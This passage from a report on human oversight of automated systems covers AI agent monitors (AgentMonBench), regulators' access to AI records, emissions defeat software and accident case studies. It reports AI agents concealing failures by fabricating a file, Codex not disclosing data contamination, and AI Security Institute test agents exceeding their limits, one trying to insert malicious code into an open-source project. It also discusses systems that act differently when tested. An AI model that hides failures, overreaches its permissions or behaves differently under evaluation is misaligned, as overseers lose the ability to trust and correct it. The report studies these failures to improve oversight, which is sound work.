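An inspector who fills such gaps by asking the agent may get a false explanation, because a language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match the events. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating a file. They recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw logs. An entry that the payment software writes whenever money moves is much better evidence of a refund than the agent's statement, because the agent does not write the entry.

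### Can a monitor find the decisions worth checking?

The raw record of an agent's work may be too long for anyone to read. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can pick out the decisions a user should check and point to the evidence. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software examples.

SpecGAP uses software projects that each have a detailed requirements document. The researchers deleted several requirements from each document, 484 in total, and the monitor has to work out what the program does that the shortened document no longer specifies. In research software, for example, a missing rule on how to score unanswered questions could reverse the ranking of two AI models.

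In SilentSwap, the document stays complete, but each program contains five changes that contradict it and still pass the existing tests. For example, a program might accept an answer that is similar to the right one when the document requires an exact match.

FeedbackTrace uses real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of published logs that Baumann and colleagues assembled. Each record stops just before the user objects, and the monitor has to identify the decision that led to the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

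Sun and colleagues tested eight models on the original material and then on a version organised by their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. In this method, a program that uses no AI groups related pieces of code or steps of a run, links the groups and keeps a reference to each original source. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models for finding the right evidence, on scales from 0 to 1.

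| Set | Original material | Organised version |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

All eight models found evidence better with the organised version on all three sets, but they did not always understand it better. On FeedbackTrace, one model pointed to a relevant step more often with the graph, although its evidence as a whole was judged slightly less adequate.

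On average, three models reading the original FeedbackTrace records found a relevant step in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. The monitors are least reliable on long runs, where an overseer most needs help.

FeedbackTrace also contains only decisions that a user noticed, so a good score on it does not show that a monitor would find what users miss. SilentSwap provides better evidence on this because the researchers planted the changes themselves.

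Sun and colleagues tried the method on five research tasks with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In one, some of a model's evaluation data had got into its training data, so the model only appeared to improve. The monitor traced the added samples to their source, told the user and kept the earlier version. Without the monitor, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. Five cases show that the method can work, but they are too few to show how often it would. The benchmark scores describe AI models, and whether people make better decisions with such a monitor still needs to be tested.

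### Who can see what

Good records help only people who can access them. While software that ranks job applicants is in use, access might typically look like this.

| Person or body | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User (the recruiter) | The applications and the ranking on the screen | The code, or patterns across thousands of cases |
| Deployer (the employer) | Its own applications, rankings and logs | The code, or results at other employers |
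| Provider (the software company) | The code and the tests behind it | Live cases, unless the software reports back to it |
| Regulator | Documents and records that it requests | Decisions as they happen |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Their own application and the outcome | The ranking, or how others fared |

No one on this list has complete information. The provider could explain a strange score but may never learn of it, and the applicant, who has the strongest reason to complain, has nothing to compare the score with.

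Commercial secrecy accounts for part of this. Biewer and colleagues, whose fairness monitor works without the code, point out that the owner of a device usually does not own its software and has no right to examine how it works. Privacy rules also restrict access, because an inspector who wants to compare applicants needs other people's personal data. The rules that protect applicants therefore make it harder to discover that a program treats them unfairly.

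Even a provider with a lot of data lacks some information. Anthropic could analyse far more sessions than outside researchers, but it could not tell whether anyone used the code after a session ended.

The EU has given regulators stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are often built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of these models. Articles 91 to 93 allow it to demand documents and information, evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

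Under these powers, officials can test a model while customers are using it and ask for records of past activity. The articles do not give them a continuous view of what agents built on the model are doing for customers. An evaluation is therefore informative about ordinary use only to the extent that the model behaves the same way when tested.

### The diesel case

European car regulators once relied on an emissions test that differed greatly from ordinary driving. Before a new model could go on sale, it had to pass this test on rollers in a laboratory. The car followed a single published speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle, which lasted 1,180 seconds and consisted largely of constant speeds and repeated patterns.

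*On the road with RTLola* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) describes how Volkswagen's engine software recognised emissions tests and kept the exhaust clean during them, while in normal driving the cars polluted far more. By the time the scandal broke in 2015, manufacturers had put tampered cleaning systems into millions of diesel cars. Researchers at West Virginia University had already measured the excess emissions by attaching portable equipment to cars on American roads.

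The regulators had tested real cars with their real software. Their mistake was to test them only under conditions that the software could recognise.

#### Driving almost the same test

Volkswagen's software was so closely fitted to the official cycle that small departures from it raised emissions considerably. Computer scientists turned this weakness into a rule called robust cleanness. Let v(t) be the car's speed at time t in a new test and v₀(t) its speed in the official one. Let N and N₀ be the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that the car emits per kilometre in each. The rule states that

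if |v(t) − v₀(t)| ≤ κᵢ at every moment, then |N − N₀| ≤ κₒ.

Two nearly identical journeys must therefore produce similar emissions. As with the fairness monitor, someone has to choose the limits, here κᵢ and κₒ.

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this with a real car and two altered versions of the official cycle. In one, the speed differed from the official test by less than 15 km/h, and NOx emissions changed by only about 24 mg/km. In the other, the speed differed by less than 14 km/h, but the car emitted 3.24 times as much NOx, an increase of 404 mg/km, which implies a rise from roughly 180 to 584 mg/km. The testers didn't need access to the code, but they had to pick a revealing variant, and one of their two revealed nothing.

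#### A road test with a phone

The EU has since replaced the old cycle with a more varied one and added tests on public roads. A valid road test lasts 90 to 120 minutes, with about a third of the distance driven at each of urban, rural and motorway speeds. The start and finish may differ in altitude by at most 100 metres, and the driver must accelerate neither too gently nor too aggressively. Many different journeys meet these conditions, so software cannot recognise a test just by matching one known speed profile.

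The official equipment for measuring a car's emissions costs about €250,000. *RTLola on Board* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2021) presented a much cheaper alternative, an Android app called LolaDrives. The driver plugs a €10 adapter into the car's diagnostic port, and the adapter sends data to the phone. The app uses the air flow, the fuel use and readings from a NOx sensor in the exhaust pipe to calculate how much NOx the car emits. It works only if the car makes these data available.

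LolaDrives contains a runtime monitor that checks the conditions for a valid test during the drive. Some failures, such as exceeding 160 km/h, are final, but others are not. Between the 90th and the 120th minute, the verdict can switch between valid and invalid several times, because the monitor evaluates the test as if it ended at that moment.

#### Two Audis

The researchers made six drives in two rented diesel cars, an Audi A6 from 2020 and its successor from 2021. Only one drive in each car met all the conditions for a valid drive. The other four failed for ordinary reasons, such as too little acceleration in town or a faulty adapter. The table separates what the sensors measured on the valid drives from what Biewer and colleagues later predicted for laboratory tests that nobody carried out.

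| NOx emissions in mg/km | Audi from 2020 | Audi from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit on the road | 168 | 120 |
| Measured on the valid road test | 215 | 30 |
| Predicted for the old laboratory cycle | 86 | 9 |
| Predicted for the worst variant of that cycle | 182 | 11 |

The older car exceeded the road limit by 28%, while the newer one stayed far below it. The results are only indicators in law, because nobody had calibrated the cars' sensors and their precision is unknown. The older car's sensor would have had to read more than a quarter too high to explain the excess. But the finding rests on one valid drive, and the car emitted only 100 mg/km on its other drive, which was invalid.

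Biewer and colleagues predicted each car's NOx emissions by averaging what it had emitted on the road at similar speeds and accelerations. A search program looked for the variant of the old cycle that would raise emissions most while keeping speeds within 15 km/h of the original. They allowed the older car a rise of 88 mg/km, which put its ceiling at 174 mg/km, and the search found a variant with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km. The newer car's ceiling was 49 mg/km, and the search found no variant with a prediction above 11 mg/km.

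The older car's result is a reason to test that variant in a laboratory, but it isn't evidence of fraud. The researchers could not run that test because rental companies usually forbid tests on rollers. The prediction also assumes that a given speed and acceleration always produce about the same emissions. That assumption would be wrong if the car's software recognised the whole test, so the car's real result on the official cycle could be quite different from 86.

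#### How far an outsider can get

An outsider with a phone and a cheap adapter can find good evidence that a car breaks an emissions limit. Finding out why is harder, because a worn part, an unusual journey or deliberate programming could all raise emissions. In Volkswagen's case, researchers analysed the engine software and proved that it contained code for detecting the official test.

The outsider also depends on sensor readings that pass through the manufacturer's own electronics, and a dishonest manufacturer could in principle falsify those readings too. Electric cars do not have to provide the standard diagnostic port, so inspectors may have to use each manufacturer's own protocol. Drivers who share their records also give up some privacy, because the files may contain the vehicle's identification number and location. LolaDrives therefore uploads them only if the driver agrees.

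Field measurements like these have an advantage over laboratory experiments because the cars, doctors and patients are real, but they allow less control over the circumstances. An inspector can find excess NOx in a road test or a falling detection rate in a hospital's figures, but usually needs a controlled comparison or a look inside the system to establish the cause.

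## Accident and incident reports on inspection when something went wrong

Field measurements average over many cars, doctors or sessions, so they rarely show what one overseer could see and do in the minutes before a disaster. Investigators can often reconstruct this from e-mails, sensor data and video. For each of five cases between 2010 and 2026, the useful questions are whether a sign of trouble was visible, whether anybody saw and understood it, whether there was still time to respond, and whether that person could act.

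### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

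The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer order into smaller orders and sends them to exchanges. Days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was full, and never tested whether the function still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. When customer orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran Power Peg and sent smaller orders without stopping.

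| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 | Staff have received 97 of these e-mails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see large holdings building up in one account |
| The next 45 minutes | Engineers look for the cause while the router continues to trade |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

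The first sign was visible almost an hour and a half before the harm began. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A message that Power Peg was disabled could also have looked harmless to someone who did read it, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier.

Senior staff did notice the second sign, the growing holdings, when the market opened. But their monitoring screen had no alarms and did not show each account's limits, so viewers had to know them by heart. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. The account with these holdings had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Because the account collected holdings from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these came from.

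Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly, then spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. In one attempt to fix it, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The engineers could change the system but did not understand it well enough to do so safely.

Knight's engineers could have limited the loss by disconnecting the router, without finding the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do this. Disconnecting would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders, so it is a hard decision for an engineer to make alone in the first few minutes. EU trading rules require firms to have a cancel-all command, but a firm still has to decide beforehand who may use it and when.

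A runtime monitor could have caught the error sooner by checking that the router never bought or sold more shares than the customer ordered. A finite trace is enough to show that this rule has been broken. Another part of Knight's software had already recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to the router. The SEC lists a comparison of orders entering and leaving the router among the controls that Knight lacked.

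Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight reviewed the incident and fixed that system, but the review was too narrow to help with the next fault because it did not broadly reconsider whether Knight's other systems could send faulty orders.

### The Tempe crash, March 2018

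On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The safety driver behind the wheel was not looking, unlike the people at Knight, who saw the trouble but did not understand it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and a cabin camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

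| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
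| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but did not alert the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact, when it was less than four metres away. Most of this delay came from two design decisions.

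The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. Each time the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" or "bicycle", the system treated the pedestrian as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers told investigators that they often encountered this on test drives.

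Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before any emergency braking. Engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the driver to step in during that second. But the system did not alert the driver when that second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the system only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, although braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

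#### Would an attentive driver have had time?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. The upper end applies if the driver saw her as soon as the sensors detected her, but the car was then still coming out of a bend, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about two seconds of full braking to stop, which left the driver just under two seconds to react.

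That is less than the 2.72-second average in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined. But many drivers in those experiments were busy with another task, while Uber required its drivers to keep their hands and feet close to the controls. Braking too late to avoid the crash could still have made it less severe. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or softened the impact therefore seems reasonable, though the driver would have had less time to spare than "four seconds" suggests.

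The driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The crash is therefore a poor example of the vigilance decrement, in which attention fades over time, because her attention was divided from the start. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, so she may well have learned to expect nothing to happen, but the record of one drive cannot show how the habit formed.

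#### Who watched the driver?

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A cabin camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

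Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would not have needed the driver to act.

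When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's automatic braking on and put a second person back in the car. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The chime could correct a distracted driver during the trip, whereas the old camera only recorded video for someone to watch later.

### The trading pause of May 2010

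The one-second wait in Tempe took time away from the driver, but an automatic pause can also give people time, as one did during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, examines the causes.

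The trouble centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. An investment fund was using a program to sell a large number of these contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts to 20,000, it would sell 1,800 instead of 900. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

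Trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price began to recover. The program kept running until 2:51, as the price rose.

According to IFM (2011), an educational institute for the financial industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. The pause is meant to prevent a chain reaction in which falling prices trigger automatic sell orders, which push prices down further. It starts when those orders would otherwise be filled at prices outside a preset range.

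Everyone in the market could see the price falling, but nobody could have worked out why during the five-second pause. The regulators' staff took almost five months to do so. The pause helped because nobody had to know the cause before trading stopped. It was triggered by a limit on price movements set in advance, an example of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. Traders then only had to decide whether to keep their own orders. Two years later, Knight's router had no such automatic halt.

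The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the recovery. The pause began exactly when the E-Mini reached its lowest price of the day, which supports this claim. But a safeguard that reacts to extreme prices will often be followed by less extreme ones even if it has no effect, and nobody can test what would have happened that afternoon without it. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee also warned that five seconds could be too short if important news broke. Prices might then be falling for a good reason, and traders would need time to read the news before acting.

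### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

A halt gives people more time to inspect a system only if enough people are available to do so. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver stops and takes turns. Sometimes a car also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The staff give advice, but the car continues to drive itself.

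| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the power cut | The cars pass most dark junctions without difficulty |
| Towards evening | More cars ask for confirmation than the remote staff can answer, and cars wait in the road |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and starts parking cars or recalling them |
| The next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing the cars had coped well at first. The overload therefore built up over some hours, so Waymo in principle had time to notice it.

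Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, which can work well if the cars need help at different times. Suppose every request takes a minute to answer. If each car asks once an hour, about 50 requests arrive per minute, and 70 people can handle them. But if 300 cars ask in the same minute, the last of them waits about four minutes, even if no other car needs help. It may then reach another dark junction and have to ask again.

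An organisation that staffs for the average number of requests assumes that its systems get into difficulty independently of one another. A power cut breaks that assumption because it affects every car in the area at once. Someone supervising 20 AI agents that all depend on the same database would face the same problem if the database failed.

#### How bad was it?

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 cars stalled. In a filing to the state regulator, however, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and the same car could stop several times. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the others someone had to retrieve the car.

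Even a small share of blocked cars can seriously hinder an emergency response. The city's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

People outside the company saw these obstructions but could not clear them easily. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. The company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A California law passed in 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

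#### Fewer questions or more staff?

Waymo said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but its main remedy was to reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. It can now tell all its cars in an area about a power cut, so one person's decision about the area replaces thousands about single junctions. The cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

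The new arrangement is sensible if remote staff almost always told the cars to go ahead, since the checks then mostly added delay. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road. But if staff sometimes stopped a car from making a dangerous move, the new arrangement removes that protection. Counting how often the staff's answer differed from what the car would have done alone would show which is the case.

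### The AI Security Institute's cyber test, July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' capabilities, including hacking. In July 2026, it ran a security exercise with AI agents 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. One of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected it. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

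The maintainer did not work for AISI and was not overseeing its test. But the project required a person to approve every change, so the maintainer could block changes and had no need to hurry. The maintainer also knew the project and had good reason to be wary of a stranger's code. Few overseers in the other cases had any of these advantages.

AISI's staff could stop the agents at any moment but did not know that they needed to, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July and may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began to examine the activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

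One alert maintainer does not show that human review reliably stops malicious code. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, though they had less reason than the maintainer to be suspicious. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and was "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and tighter limits on what agents can reach on the internet. With those limits, fewer harmful actions would reach an outside reviewer.

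The ten runs also provide little evidence of how often agents behave like this in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But in other runs, agents exceeded their limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

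### What accident reports leave out

Organisations usually investigate at length only when something has gone badly wrong. If overseers stopped 990 of 1,000 dangerous faults, there might be ten accident reports, all describing failures of oversight. A reader of those reports could easily conclude that oversight never works, although it worked 99% of the time. The AISI report is unusual because it describes a success, but AISI wrote it because so much else had gone wrong.

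Successful interventions can be recorded as accidents. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode. In one, the driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the car's lane, but hit a parked car. The driver may have prevented a head-on collision, but the event is on the list only because the test car hit the parked one.

Companies could fill this gap, because they often have the data. Uber's drivers had to report each time they took over and could mark it as hazardous. But when US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their driverless vehicles, none disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a year with few accidents means the cars needed little help or the staff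 were very good at giving it.

Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, but it kept records only of the video checks that found a violation. Those records don't show whether it caught the 18 in 20 checks, which would be alarming, or in 2,000, which would be much less so. Even failures may go uncounted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first did not give the state regulator the number of cars that stalled after the power cut. San Francisco told the same regulator that the city's own records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency crews.

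Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Once investigators know that Power Peg caused Knight's losses, 97 e-mails naming it seem impossible to miss. We can't judge whether staff should have noticed them without knowing how many other automatic e-mails they received on an ordinary day, and the SEC's order does not give that number. In Tempe, a police officer who later drove towards the crash site could see, from 194 metres away, a colleague standing in for the pedestrian, but the officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew that somebody would be there. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds is more useful because it allows for the bend and for where drivers normally look.

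A report's purpose also affects what it covers. The SEC had to show that Knight broke a rule requiring certain controls, so its order focuses on missing controls. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and by law does not assign blame, which gives it more reason to examine the car's design as well as the driver. CME Group and Waymo were describing their own systems and had reputations to protect.

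Accident reports are the best evidence of how oversight fails in real conditions, because researchers could not let a trading firm lose $460 million to test whether its staff would disconnect the router. A single well-documented case can refute the assumption that a person will step in because it is their job, but estimating how often people do step in requires records of the days when nothing went wrong.
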